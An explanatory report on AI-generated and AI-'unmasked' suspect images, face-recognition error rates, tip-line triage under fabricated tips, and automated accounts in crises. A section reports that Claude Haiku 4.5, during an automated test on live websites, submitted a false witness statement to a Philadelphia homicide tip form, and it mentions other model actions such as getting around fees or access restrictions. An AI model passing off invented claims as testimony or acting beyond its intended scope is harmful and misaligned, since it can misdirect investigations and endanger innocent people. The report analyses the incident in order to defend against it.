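The test with half-faces could overstate or understate how well the tools work. The generated face kept the original's pose and lighting, which probably raised its score, but removing half the face is a harder test than covering it with a mask that follows the line of the jaw, which may have lowered it. The test with senators' pictures avoids both problems because it compares a masked photograph with a portrait from another occasion. It may still overstate how well the tools work, because senators are famous and the models may have seen their faces during training.

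Cooper and Farid also had each tool unmask the same senator 100 times. ChatGPT's versions scored from 0.29 to 0.54 against the senator's real portrait, averaging 0.42. Gemini's scored from 0.21 to 0.36, averaging 0.28. Someone who makes ten versions of an unknown suspect can't tell which is closest to the real face, and will probably share the one that looks most realistic or most like a person they already suspect.

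### Searching for the unmasked face

A face recognition search needs a cutoff, the similarity score above which two faces count as the same person. Raising the cutoff lets in fewer strangers but excludes more correct matches. The false match rate is the share of image pairs showing different people that the system wrongly matches, and the false non-match rate is the share of image pairs showing the same person that it fails to match.

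Cooper and Farid set their cutoffs by fitting a bell curve to the scores of different people. For a false match rate of one in a million, the cutoff has to be about 4.75 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 0.04 + 4.75 × 0.08 = 0.42. ChatGPT's 100 versions of one senator also averaged 0.42, so about half of them would pass. None of Gemini's versions of the same senator would pass.

The table gives non-match rates for ArcFace and for AdaFace, a newer system that the researchers used as a check. The figures for AI-unmasked faces combine ChatGPT's and Gemini's versions of the senators. The last column is a separate calculation of how many wrong people a search of 10 million faces would return.

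| False match rate | Two real photographs missed (ArcFace) | AI-unmasked faces missed (ArcFace) | AI-unmasked faces missed (AdaFace) | Wrong people among 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000% | 8.1% | 6.3% | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0000% | 17.3% | 13.7% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 28.6% | 23.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.0006% | 40.7% | 33.8% | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0049% | 52.3% | 44.5% | 10 |

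If police searched 10 million driver's license photographs with an AI-unmasked face, ArcFace at a false match rate of 0.01 percent would return about 1,000 wrong people (10,000,000 × 0.0001) and miss the right person 28.6 percent of the time. Tightening the false match rate to 0.0001 percent would reduce the wrong people to about 10, but the search would then miss the right person 52.3 percent of the time. A detective who investigated everyone on that shorter list would more often than not find only innocent people.

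Searching with a second real photograph would also return about 10 wrong people at that setting, so no face match should be enough for an arrest. But the right person would almost certainly be on the list too, and detectives could find him by checking alibis and phone records. With the AI face, they might clear everyone and not know whether the search had failed.

This example assumes that the right person is among the 10 million, with one good photograph. It also assumes that strangers match an AI-generated face as often as they match a real one, which Cooper and Farid did not test. If the generated faces are unusually average, they could match more strangers. The measured rates come from people of the same gender and race, so a search of a mixed database might return fewer wrong people, although relatives and lookalikes would add some.

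The rarest rates are also estimates. Four hundred faces form only 79,800 pairs, too few to measure a one-in-a-million event, so that row depends on the bell curve being accurate far from its center. The tiny non-match rates for real photographs depend on it too, since a single miss among 100 pairs would be a rate of 1 percent. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures because AdaFace also shows it.

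Cooper and Farid did not run the original masked photographs through the search for comparison, so their results don't show whether the invented mouth and chin helped. The visible part of the face may account for most of the similarity. They also tested masked faces rather than blurred ones, so the 52.3 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for a sharpened picture from a security camera.

An appeal to the public works somewhat like this search, except that viewers compare the picture with everyone they know and have no cutoff for how close a match must be. If a picture reaches a million people, some of them will know a man who resembles it, whether or not the picture resembles the suspect.

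### The Charlie Kirk manhunt

On September 10, 2025, someone shot and killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. The next day the FBI published two pictures of a man in a cap and sunglasses and asked for help identifying "this person of interest," as The Signal's *FBI releases photos of 'person of interest' in Kirk assassination* (2025) reports. Several X users asked Grok to enhance the pictures.

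When a user asked Grok to improve the quality of the suspect's picture, it returned a different man, who looked like Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. Grok also changed the clothes, which mattered because the suspect's face was partly hidden and an acquaintance might well have recognized the shirt. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* found that the shirt's design, a US flag with what seemed to be an eagle, had become a white patch covered in random shapes. Another altered picture gave the man black shoelaces instead of white ones.

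The Washington County Sheriff's Office, also in Utah, posted one of the Grok pictures on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect." The picture showed a watch that was not in any of the FBI's pictures. FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* reports that people shared the post more than 1,000 times. The office later added a note that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced, but left it up and said that government agencies were discouraged from deleting posts. An agency worried about deleting posts could save a copy for its records and still take the picture down.

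Some altered pictures also looked official. A few had a FOX 13 watermark, presumably because someone had given the AI tool a real picture from the station. An account on X posted a "high-resolution" video with the FBI's real tip number, and Lead Stories (2025) reports that the video's maker admitted using generative AI.

The best-documented harm came after the arrest. Authorities took Tyler Robinson, a 22-year-old from Utah, into custody on September 12 and published his mugshot. People compared it with the AI picture, which they wrongly assumed the FBI had also published. They noticed that the ears, mouth and shape of the face were different, and concluded that the FBI had the wrong man. DW's *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025) traces these differences to the AI picture.

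Jim Bueermann, a former police chief who leads a policing research group, told FOX 13 that the pictures would waste the FBI's time. He also thought some people might not call if the person they suspected didn't look like the most popular picture. Both effects are plausible, but the second would be very hard to detect because the FBI has no record of calls people decided not to make. Bueermann was making predictions during the manhunt, and the reports don't identify a false lead that came from an AI picture.

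Several people received threats during the manhunt, but apparently not because of AI enhancement. X users falsely named a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto as the killer. *Viral 'Michael Mallinson' Photo Does NOT Match* (Schenk, 2025) includes a post from September 10, before the FBI had published any pictures to enhance. An AFP report published by RNZ (2025) describes death threats to a woman whose picture prominent accounts had spread, but does not connect the threats to an altered image. People accused the wrong person within hours using ordinary photographs, as they had with Sunil Tripathi.

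### Minneapolis, Tongyeong and Fort Smith

In January 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minneapolis. According to Cooper and Farid, people online asked Grok to remove the mask, and the resulting picture led them to misidentify the agent as Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. Grove published a denial titled "No, Steve Grove is not the name of the ICE agent."

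There was no police appeal to correct in this case. The agent's employer could identify him, but the government had not released his name, and the public wanted it. A warning about AI pictures might have helped Grove, but people would have been just as eager for a name. The case also shows that the generated face doesn't have to look much like the person people accuse. Once a clear face exists, someone can attach a name to it, and later viewers may take the picture as evidence that the name is right.

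On June 10, 2026, an intruder killed a woman in her 60s at her home in Tongyeong, South Korea, setting off a manhunt. The only useful footage showed him at night in a hat and mask, and his eyes were not clear. Later that month, people on Instagram shared a picture of a heavyset man in a hat and mask whose eyes, eyebrows and brow ridge were easy to see. Commenters guessed from these features that the killer was a foreigner, and one suggested he was a Central Asian migrant worker, Herald Business reports.

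Police said the picture had not come from them, did not match their footage and could not be evidence. Herald Business describes it as likely the work of AI or other editing software, so AI is probable but not certain. There is good documentation of the xenophobic comments but little of any effect on detectives. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Suspect Image Disrupts Murder Investigation in Tongyeong* claims a disruption in its title, but the entry is itself AI-generated and gives no example of an officer who followed a false lead.

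The police did not publish their own footage until July 27, almost seven weeks after the murder. They had received 116 tips by August 3, when they announced that they had corrected errors in the footage, improved its quality and concluded that the suspect was a man of average build, about 175 centimeters tall (Kang (2026), in the Segye Ilbo newspaper). Estimating height is a more modest use of image processing than drawing a face, because investigators can compare the figure with something of known size in the same scene.

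The result is also evidence against the Instagram picture, because the police no longer thought the suspect was unusually large. In early July they had described him as a well-built man in his 30s or 40s, according to the Seoul Shinmun newspaper (2026). Whoever made the picture may have followed that description.

Then, on August 8, the national broadcaster SBS showed a different face on its program "Unanswered Questions." *'Unanswered Questions' Dives Into Unsolved Tongyeong Murder Case Amid Rife Rumors* (Kim, 2026) calls the image an "AI-corrected montage" of the suspect. It gave him a slender face, arched eyebrows, prominent cheekbones, and strong lines around his nose and lips. The program made it with an expert, but the suspect had been wearing a mask, no camera had properly recorded his face, and no witness who had seen it was mentioned. Viewers who had also seen the Instagram picture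 now had two incompatible portraits of him.

The program's other clues had a firmer basis. A footwear specialist identified the model of the intruder's shoes, which was no longer on sale, and his walk suggested that his right foot might be flat. A neighbor could recognize the shoes or the walk without seeing the face under the mask.

By mid-September the police had still not found the killer. The Seoul Shinmun reports that YouTubers had entered the family's home and named neighbors as suspects, and that police had gone to the house several times. The newspaper does not connect this to AI pictures, and the long wait for an arrest would probably have attracted amateur detectives even without them.

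In August 2026, a gunman in Fort Smith, a town in Canada's Northwest Territories, injured three people outside a festival venue early on a Saturday. Police had only a few blurry stills, and residents were sheltering indoors. Soon after police published the stills, people began sharing versions in which AI had sharpened the suspect's face and guessed at some of his features. Some people said they had hoped for a clearer picture.

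At noon the same day, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police said the pictures "do not match the descriptors of the suspect" and asked people to stop sharing them, according to Cabin Radio's *AI-manipulated images of Fort Smith suspect vex police*. The suspect was still at large when the shelter order ended that afternoon. The documented harm in this case is small. Police had to issue a correction during a search, and people looking out for a dangerous man had a false picture of him, but nobody appears to have identified the wrong person.

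An AI-enhanced picture can endanger an innocent person who resembles it, even if nobody attaches a name to it. After a blog in Belize published an AI-enhanced picture of a supposed murder suspect, police officer Stacy Smith said that it looked entirely different from the person in custody, "both in feature and age." Greater Belize Media's *Police Slam 'Reckless' AI Suspect Post Amid Funez Murder Investigation* also reports her concern that somebody in Belize City might look like the man in the picture. Police could make this comparison because they already had a suspect. Police who are still searching can show that an altered picture adds details to the original, but they may not be able to show that the picture is wrong.

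### When police make the portrait

Some police forces make AI portraits themselves. In Goodyear, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix, a police artist draws a sketch from a witness's description, and ChatGPT turns it into a picture that looks like a photograph. The police hope people will pay more attention to a lifelike face than to a pencil drawing.

The argument in favor is that police have always published sketches, which are invented faces too. A sketch depends on the memory of someone who may have been terrified, and on an artist's skill in turning words into a face. If police can publish a sketch, it seems odd to forbid them to publish a more polished version.

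Bueermann rejected the comparison between the Kirk pictures and a sketch. He was clearly right about those pictures, because a sketch contains a witness's memory, while the users who gave Grok an FBI picture added no information about the suspect. The Goodyear method is better in this respect because it starts with someone who saw the suspect.

When an image generator turns a sketch into a finished portrait, it adds details the witness may not remember. If a witness remembers a heavy brow and a thin mouth but not the nose, an artist can draw the nose faintly, and people know that a drawing is approximate. The generator has to give the nose a definite shape and add skin texture, wrinkles and a hairline, all of which look as certain as the features the witness remembered. The witness can correct obvious errors but not details they never noticed, and they might begin to remember the portrait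 instead of the man's real face.

A lifelike portrait may well bring in more tips, but that would be weak evidence that it works, since the Grok pictures were popular too. A department would need to compare how often tips about the portrait and tips about the sketch lead to the right person, and it can't yet do that if it has published only a few portraits. It could improve the odds of finding the right person by publishing the sketch alongside the portrait, labeling the portrait as AI-generated within the picture itself, and listing the features the witness actually described.

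IdentiFace, by Liu and colleagues, is a more serious attempt to make such portraits accurate. It combines a very poor photograph, a rough sketch and a written description to generate a face, then searches a database and shows the user the closest real person. The user compares both faces with their memory, marks any area that looks wrong, describes the change and tries again.

In simulations with two collections of photographs, the best version found the right person 84 and 85 percent of the time, up from 66 and 70 percent with a single attempt. A general image generator given only a written description found the right person less than 1 percent of the time.

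But the simulations gave the system help that police wouldn't have. Software made the "rough" sketches from photographs of the right person, so they contained accurate information about the face. The simulated witness also rejected changes that moved the portrait away from the right face, unless the search had already found the right person. A real witness would have to judge each change from memory.

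The researchers also tested the system with eight volunteers, who tried to reproduce the faces of six people. They succeeded in 20 of 24 trials, usually within about ten minutes. But the volunteers could see a photograph of the target throughout, and a trial ended in success as soon as the search returned the right person, which nobody would know in a real case.

The database held about 18,200 faces, and one with millions would contain many more lookalikes. All four failures involved two of the six people, and for each of those two the search kept returning the same wrong face. This is worrying because a witness who sees the same stranger after every correction may start to think the computer has found the culprit. Defense lawyers would have good reason to object, since the witness's later identification could depend as much on the search result as on memory of the crime.

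So far, IdentiFace provides evidence that a detailed sketch helps a computer find a face, but it does not show that witnesses can supply that detail. In a fairer test, volunteers would see a stranger briefly, wait a day or two, and then build the face from memory. Even if they succeeded, police could use the resulting images privately as one source of leads, without publishing a lifelike picture of a person who may not exist.

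### How to publish an appeal

Police should begin by publishing their best original picture as a full-size file on their own website. A news site or social media platform may shrink the picture, which makes it blurrier and gives people another reason to "fix" it. Police should also release any other frames that show the suspect's clothes, shoes or walk. The FBI eventually released six images in the Kirk case, and DW notes that only one showed the face from the front.

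People can recognize someone they know from a poor picture. According to the prosecutors' charges against Robinson, his mother saw the suspect's picture in the news and thought it looked like her son. People recognize friends and relatives partly by their posture, build and clothes, which are often visible in footage too poor to identify a stranger. An appeal therefore has to reach people who know the suspect, and making the face look sharper to everyone else helps very little.

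If police need to process the picture, they should keep the original, publish it beside the processed version, and explain what they changed. They can explain brightening or cropping in one sentence, but they can't explain a generated face because nobody can tell which parts of it are real.

The appeal should also state what the picture does not show. In Tongyeong, police could have announced in June that their camera had not clearly recorded the suspect's eyes, which would have given anyone who saw the Instagram picture a simple way to reject it. The appeal should also describe the person's role accurately. When police want to question someone, "person of interest" is more accurate than "killer", although many readers will treat the two as the same.

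Police sometimes withhold details so that they can recognize a tip from someone with real knowledge. They can still say that the face is unclear, because the killer learns nothing new from a statement like "We have no picture of the lower half of his face."

Police should warn against altered versions in their first announcement. The police in Fort Smith reacted quickly, but people were already sharing the altered pictures. The warning could be as short as "AI cannot make this picture clearer. It will show you someone else's face." Police could also add a short caption to the picture with the case number and web address. This would tell people where to find the original, but it wouldn't prove that a copy is genuine, since a caption can survive alteration, as a television station's watermark did in the altered Kirk pictures.

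Officers in neighboring agencies need the warning too. The sheriff's office in Utah was not running the investigation and apparently found its "clearer" picture online. A firm rule that other agencies link to the lead agency's post and never upload their own copy would have prevented the mistake. An agency that makes an error should replace the picture and not just add a note, because people who have already copied the picture will not see the note.

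The appeal should name one place for tips and ask people not to post names publicly. The FBI directed people to a single page for the case. Using one channel lets investigators compare tips and publish corrections where people are already looking. Callers still may not have seen the real picture, because the fake video also included the FBI's phone number, so the form should ask which picture prompted the tip and let the sender attach it. Staff can then give less weight to tips that depend on a watch or jaw that AI invented, which will matter more when there are many tips.

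Once police rule out a wrongly accused person, they also need to clear that person's name quickly. After the Kirk shooting, officers detained and released two people. That night, the FBI and Utah's public safety department issued a joint statement in which they gave both full names and said authorities had initially taken them in as suspects. By then, people were sharing one man's name with a photograph of him in handcuffs. KBSI's *2 initially detained in Charlie Kirk shooting threatened* reports that the two still received threats, although Utah's public safety commissioner said the next day that they "were not suspects" and did not deserve the harassment.

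The statement came quickly, but it repeated the word that was causing the harm. It would have been better to begin by saying that neither man was involved. A denial can introduce a person's name to people who had never heard it, so police should use the name only if it is already circulating widely, and ideally after speaking to the person. They should also give the person a direct contact for reporting threats.

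Sometimes police can't clear a person because they haven't finished checking, or because commenting on one name would make their silence about the next one look like confirmation. They can still say that they have not named anyone and that only their own pictures show the suspect.

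## Running a tip line when false tips are cheap to make

After police publish a picture and a phone number, someone has to read the tips that come in. On the evening of September 11, 2025, about 32 hours after the shooting of Charlie Kirk, Utah Governor Spencer Cox announced that the FBI had received more than 7,000 leads and tips. That is roughly 220 an hour about a single crime, compared with the bureau's usual rate of about 180 an hour for all crimes nationwide.

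Some investigations attract tips for much longer. In March 2021, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told the Senate that the public had sent more than 270,000 digital media tips about the attack on the US Capitol, an average of about 4,900 a day for nearly eight weeks. Smaller forces handle far fewer tips, such as the 116 that police in Tongyeong received.

None of these totals shows how many tips were fabricated. Most of the honest tips were probably useless too. The governor said the information that led to Tyler Robinson came through a family friend, who contacted a sheriff's office.

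### What staff do with a tip

At intake, a call-taker or a web form records what the sender claims, when they sent it and how to reach them, if they are willing to say. A fabricated tip takes up a few minutes at this stage. Staff also learn to expect nonsense, which may do more harm. During the sniper attacks around Washington, D.C., in October 2002, the killers phoned the police several times, including on the tip line, and nobody took them seriously. They left a letter complaining that the people who answered "took our calls for a hoax or joke." One of the calls had mentioned a shooting in Montgomery, Alabama, and when investigators eventually followed that up, they obtained a fingerprint and a name.

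Staff then look for duplicates. If fifty people report the same man in the same bar, one detective should deal with all fifty reports. Matching the wording catches fewer fabricated copies now that a language model can word each one differently. The copies may also look like reports from independent witnesses, which would move the story up the priority list.

Filing mistakes can cause police to overlook a good tip even when nobody is sending false ones. After two girls were murdered in Delphi, Indiana, in February 2017, a local man named Richard Allen told an officer that he had been on the same trail that afternoon. According to testimony at his trial, somebody filed the report under "Richard Allen Whiteman," mistaking his street name for his surname, and marked it as cleared. A volunteer found it in a box of old tips in 2022. A jury convicted Allen of the murders two years later.

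The next stage is triage, and its best-known failure also involved no hoax. On January 5, 2018, a person close to Nikolas Cruz called the FBI's tip line to say that Cruz had guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. The examiner searched for related tips and found an earlier report about a YouTube comment, in which a user with Cruz's name said he would be a "professional school shooter." But after consulting a supervisor, the examiner closed the tip. Forty days later, Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI admitted that its staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and sent it to the Miami office. Fabricated tips would make this kind of mistake more likely, because examiners would have less time for each call and would have recently closed many others that sounded just as alarming.

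A tip that survives triage goes to an investigator or a local office for follow-up. Reading a fabricated tip takes minutes, but following it up can take days, because investigators have to find the man named in it, check where he was and talk to his employer. The man may also have to explain to his neighbors why detectives came to his door.

### The tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia

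In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated process in which one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). They did not require it to avoid forms. The model reached a page on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases.

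At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, the model submitted a false witness statement through a police department's tip form. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description" around the street named on the page at the time in question. It also asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the fields for a name and contact details blank, so the police had no way to reply. The model may have left them blank to comply with the ban on entering personal data.

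The department's spam filter caught the message, so homicide detectives never received it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), it also never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, whose staff vet such tips, and police found no sign that anyone had breached their systems. Bonifacic (2026), in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, notes that the tip does not seem to have diverted police resources. That appears to be right about the murder investigation, although officials later had to spend time on meetings and statements about the tip.

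Police have not explained why the filter caught the tip. The cause may have been something about the computer that sent it, or it may have been the blank contact fields. If it was the blank fields, the filter would also catch a tip from a frightened neighbor who wanted to stay anonymous.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that the company had begun reviewing transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests, and only later widened the search to less serious behavior on real websites. Anthropic told the police on October 7, met them the next day and published its account on October 9. The police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said the company must strengthen its safeguards.

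Anthropic notified the police nine days after its discovery, so the other 72 days of the 81-day delay passed before Anthropic knew. The police didn't know either, and the tip seems to have sat in their spam the whole time without anyone remarking on it. That is understandable for one vague message, but a real witness's message could have sat there for just as long.

Anthropic shut down the process that had sent the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Rijo reports that the new tooling blocked every case the company had described. That is the minimum to expect, since engineers can tune a safeguard to catch the cases they already know about.

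Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other unwanted actions, such as getting around fees or access restrictions, and says the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact." This fits what the police said about their own case. But as Rijo points out, the company did not say how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often such behavior occurred. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore estimate how many other sensitive forms its models have filled in.

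No person meant to deceive the police. Anthropic wanted example tasks, and the model wrote text to fit the empty boxes on the tip form. Neither the threat of punishment nor a search for signs of malice would have stopped a tip like this. The police said that their safeguards "do not diminish the seriousness" of an AI system passing off invented information as a witness's. Their concern is reasonable, because if the same process had run on the page of another department with a weaker filter, a detective could have received the same tip.

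An examiner who read the tip would have had one good reason to doubt it besides the missing phone number, since everything in it could have come from the page. It repeated the street and the time, and referred to "the description" without describing anyone. A real witness might also give that little detail, but could usually add more when asked.

### What sixty extra tips an hour would do

A tip line can easily handle one stray message. To see the effect of a steady supply, suppose that a line can assess 180 tips an hour and receives 150 genuine ones, meaning tips from people who believe what they are reporting. Staff can keep up, with a sixth of their time to spare. All the numbers in this example are invented, although the capacity is close to the FBI's usual load.

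Now someone begins sending 60 fabricated tips an hour, or only one a minute. Arrivals rise to 210 an hour, staff still assess 180, and the backlog grows by 30 an hour. After a day, 24 × 30 = 720 tips are waiting. If staff take them in order, a new tip will wait 720 ÷ 180 = 4 hours, and by the end of the second day it will wait 8. Thirty fabricated tips an hour would have been enough to use up all the spare capacity.

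The department installs a filter that removes 80 percent of the fabricated tips and 3 percent of the genuine ones. That leaves 12 fabricated and 145.5 genuine tips an hour, a total of 157.5, so staff can keep up again and clear the backlog in 32 hours. But the filter also discards 4.5 genuine tips an hour, or 108 a day.

| Situation (all numbers invented) | Tips reaching staff per hour | Backlog after 24 hours | Genuine tips discarded per day |
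|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine tips only | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 fabricated tips an hour, no filter | 210 | 720 | 0 |
| Filter removes 80% of fabricated, 3% of genuine | 157.5 | 0 | 108 |
| Filter removes 60% of fabricated, 0.5% of genuine | 173.3 | 0 | 18 |

The last row shows why a department shouldn't choose a filter just because it catches the most fakes. The department needed to remove 30 tips an hour to keep up, and the strict filter removed 52.5. A gentler setting lets twice as many fabricated tips through but loses a sixth as many genuine ones. But the table uses averages, and tips arrive in bunches, especially just after a press conference. At 173 tips an hour, staff would often fall behind for a while. This delay might matter in a manhunt, though it would hardly matter in the investigation of a murder from 1998.

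Most of the 108 discarded tips would have led nowhere, as most tips do. But some genuine witnesses will be more likely than others to send tips with the features the filter treats as suspicious, such as a missing name, stilted English or an internet connection that hides the sender's location. Someone who is afraid of the killer has good reasons to send a tip with all of these features. The chance of losing the one tip that would solve the case could therefore be well above 3 percent.

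Fabricated tips that pass screening may take up more staff time than those that don't. Twelve fabricated tips an hour is 288 a day. If one in 20 is convincing enough for a detective to spend two hours on it, detectives spend about 29 hours a day on about 14 false leads. The backlog figures don't include those hours.

### What child-protection hotlines have learned

For years, child-protection hotlines have dealt with reports generated largely by software. US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Many companies find the material by automatically comparing files with known images. The center received 36.2 million reports in 2023.

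These reports are a useful comparison because they are mostly accurate, so any trouble they cause comes from their number and quality rather than from lies. In 2024 Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford University published a study based on interviews with police, companies and the center's staff. Officers told them they were overwhelmed, but the volume was only part of the problem. Police also couldn't tell from what the companies had sent which reports would lead to something serious. Two reports could each be about a person who had uploaded a single image, and investigating one would lead nowhere while investigating the other uncovered a child whom the uploader was abusing.

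The center reduced the load partly by letting companies bundle many reports about the same viral image into one. This removed millions of near-identical reports from the queue without discarding the incidents behind them. In 2024 the center received 20.5 million reports, which it said covered 29.2 million separate incidents. The number of reports also fell because some companies had begun to encrypt more messages, which leaves them less to find.

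Automation can also produce reports that police cannot use. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the center had received more than a million AI-related reports in the previous year, the great majority from Amazon, which had scanned data it had gathered for training AI models. The center said Amazon had not told it where the material came from, so police could not act on the reports.

A police tip line can use the same bundling, but it may not know who is sending the tips. The center knows which company sent each report and can ask that company to send better ones. A homicide unit can't do that when it gets a hundred empty tips from an unknown sender.

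### Keeping the line open to frightened witnesses

A department could eliminate almost all fabricated tips by requiring a name and a verified phone number. But it would also lose tips from witnesses who are afraid to identify themselves, such as a neighbor who saw the killer and still lives across the street from him. Philadelphia's form should keep accepting tips without a name, even though the false tip was submitted that way.

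Many websites instead ask visitors to prove they are human, for example by picking out traffic lights in photographs. Passing such a test is now weak evidence that a visitor is human. In 2024, Andreas Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zurich built software that solved every picture puzzle it encountered in one widely used version, and AI agents have improved greatly since then. A test would still stop crude scripts, but it would also shut out some people with poor eyesight. If an outside company runs the test, that company may also receive information about the visitor's computer.

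A notice next to the "submit" button may do more to prevent accidental tips. It could state that the form goes to homicide detectives and that automated systems must not use it. A hoaxer would ignore the notice, and an AI agent might too. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was working from general instructions that didn't rule out submitting forms, and a specific prohibition on the page might well have stopped it. Reading the notice would take a witness almost no time.

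Limiting how many tips one internet address can send is cheap and works well against a flood from a single computer. It would not have helped in Philadelphia, where there was only one tip. A determined sender can also get around the limit by using many addresses. Genuine witnesses may share an address if they are in the same women's shelter or public library, and so may thousands of customers of one mobile phone company. It is therefore safer to delay later tips from the same address, or put them in a separate queue, than to refuse them.

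Calling the sender back is a much better check, because a person who saw something can usually say more about it, while a fabricated tip often has nobody at the other end. But a witness who fears being identified won't leave a number. Crime Stoppers programs, which pass anonymous tips to the police, give the tipster a code number instead of asking for a name, and many let the tipster use the code to come back and answer questions. An automated process that only fills in forms would never return to answer. Some real witnesses will also be too afraid to write again, so a lack of reply should lower a tip's priority without closing it.

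Detectives can ask about something they have kept out of the news, such as what the killer was carrying. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a real witness answers correctly 60 percent of the time, since people forget and many saw only part of what happened, while someone guessing is right 5 percent of the time. A correct answer then makes the odds that the tip is genuine 12 times higher. A wrong answer cuts them by a little more than half, so a tip with a 50 percent chance of being genuine would still have about a 30 percent chance. Detectives should therefore move a tip up the list for a right answer but never discard it for a wrong one. They should also ask open questions, because "Was he carrying a red bag?" gives the detail away to everyone who is asked, including people who will send another tip tomorrow.

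Because wording is now a poor guide to which tips belong together, clustering software should group them by what they claim, such as the person named, the place, the vehicle and the time. One investigator can then take the whole group, whether it came from fifty witnesses or one hoaxer, but still has to read enough of the tips to notice if only one mentions a license plate. A sudden burst of similar tips is weak evidence of fabrication, because real sightings also come in bursts. The number of senders who can answer questions should matter more than the number of tips.

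An AI triage score, like the FBI's "lead value," helps most when the queue is long, because it brings possible threats to life to the top within seconds. An examiner who had seen a high score beside the call about Nikolas Cruz might have hesitated to close it. But a well-written false threat can also score highly, and adding a detector for AI-written text would make things worse, because such detectors often flag genuine posts. The score should decide only the order in which people read the tips. To find out what it misses, staff can read a random sample of the low-ranked tips. If two of 100 sampled tips deserved a call, the software has probably misjudged about 2 percent of the low-ranked tips, although with so small a sample the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 7 percent.

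The easiest protection is to keep everything the filter removes. In the queue example, the strict filter set aside 52.5 tips an hour, 4.5 of them genuine. If a quick look takes a quarter as long as a full assessment, looking at them all takes as much time as about 13 full assessments an hour. Fully assessing the 4.5 genuine tips as well brings the total workload to the equivalent of about 175 full assessments an hour, within the capacity of 180. This optimistically assumes that staff can recognize a genuine tip at a glance. But even a department that checks the removed tips only once a week would do better than one that deletes them automatically.

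Detectives should also be able to search the folder. A message that says only "ask about the blue truck" looks worthless when it arrives, but six months later detectives may find camera footage of a blue truck two streets from the scene. A search for "blue truck" should then bring up the message.

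## Judging automated accounts and chatbots during a breaking event

Monitoring staff mostly read posts that people wrote for each other, rather than tips sent deliberately to the police. Suppose 500 posts about a shopping center appear within twenty minutes, and some of them warn of a gunman. Staff have to work out whether many people saw him, many people copied one claim, or software wrote the posts. They may warn officers and the public about a gunman who doesn't exist if they mistake copied or automated posts for reports from many witnesses, but they may miss the few people who were there if they wrongly dismiss the posts as automated.

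An automated account, or "bot," uses software to produce some or all of its posts. A bot can forward an accurate flood warning, so identifying an account as a bot doesn't establish whether its posts are true.

### Who might be behind a surge

The simplest automated accounts post on a schedule or whenever something changes on another website. *Broker Bots* (2014), an early study of automated activity during major news events, found that by 2013 many of these accounts relied on web services such as IFTTT and dlvr.it, which anyone can set up to republish a news feed. Accounts that republish a feed repeat existing reports without adding new observations. An account run by a language model can write something new each time and answer people who reply to it.

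Engagement farms, businesses that pay people to post, like or follow in bulk, can be hard for outsiders to distinguish from people seeking views for themselves. After an earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula in July 2025, several accounts based in Papua New Guinea posted the same video of a supposed tsunami in Hawaii. AAP's *Fake Hawaii 'tsunami' video making waves on Facebook* (2025) found that the clips showed unrelated weather events. The shared video and location don't establish whether anyone paid for the posts, but an emergency manager in Honolulu wouldn't need to know that to ignore them.

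Many surges of posts come from ordinary people. *Duplicating Deceit* (2025) drew on more than 12 million posts from 2023 by accounts in India that had posted identical copies of misinformation. Fewer than 1 percent of the accounts behaved like bots. Identical wording from a hundred accounts is therefore good evidence that they are copying text, but it doesn't reliably show that they are automated.

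### Automated accounts in earlier crises

Opportunists created thousands of accounts around the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, and researchers have looked for automated accounts in most large emergencies since. Tuja Khaund and colleagues collected 1.2 million tweets about three hurricanes and a Mexican earthquake in 2017. UA Little Rock's *Social bots disrupt online communication about natural disasters* (2018) reports that automated accounts attached hoaxes and unrelated topics to the disasters' hashtags in several languages. These posts would have annoyed anyone searching the hashtags for people in trouble, but the finding doesn't show that the accounts delayed a rescue.

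*Bots Fired* (Schuchard, Crooks and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 46 million tweets about four mass shootings in the United States. Suspected bots were fewer than 1 percent of the 11.7 million accounts. Yet in the network of retweets about the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, they held 82 of the top 100 places for eigenvector centrality, which ranks an account highly if it is connected to other highly ranked accounts. A small number of automated accounts can evidently become very prominent. But accounts that retweet one another heavily can also score well, so a high rank doesn't show that people believed them.

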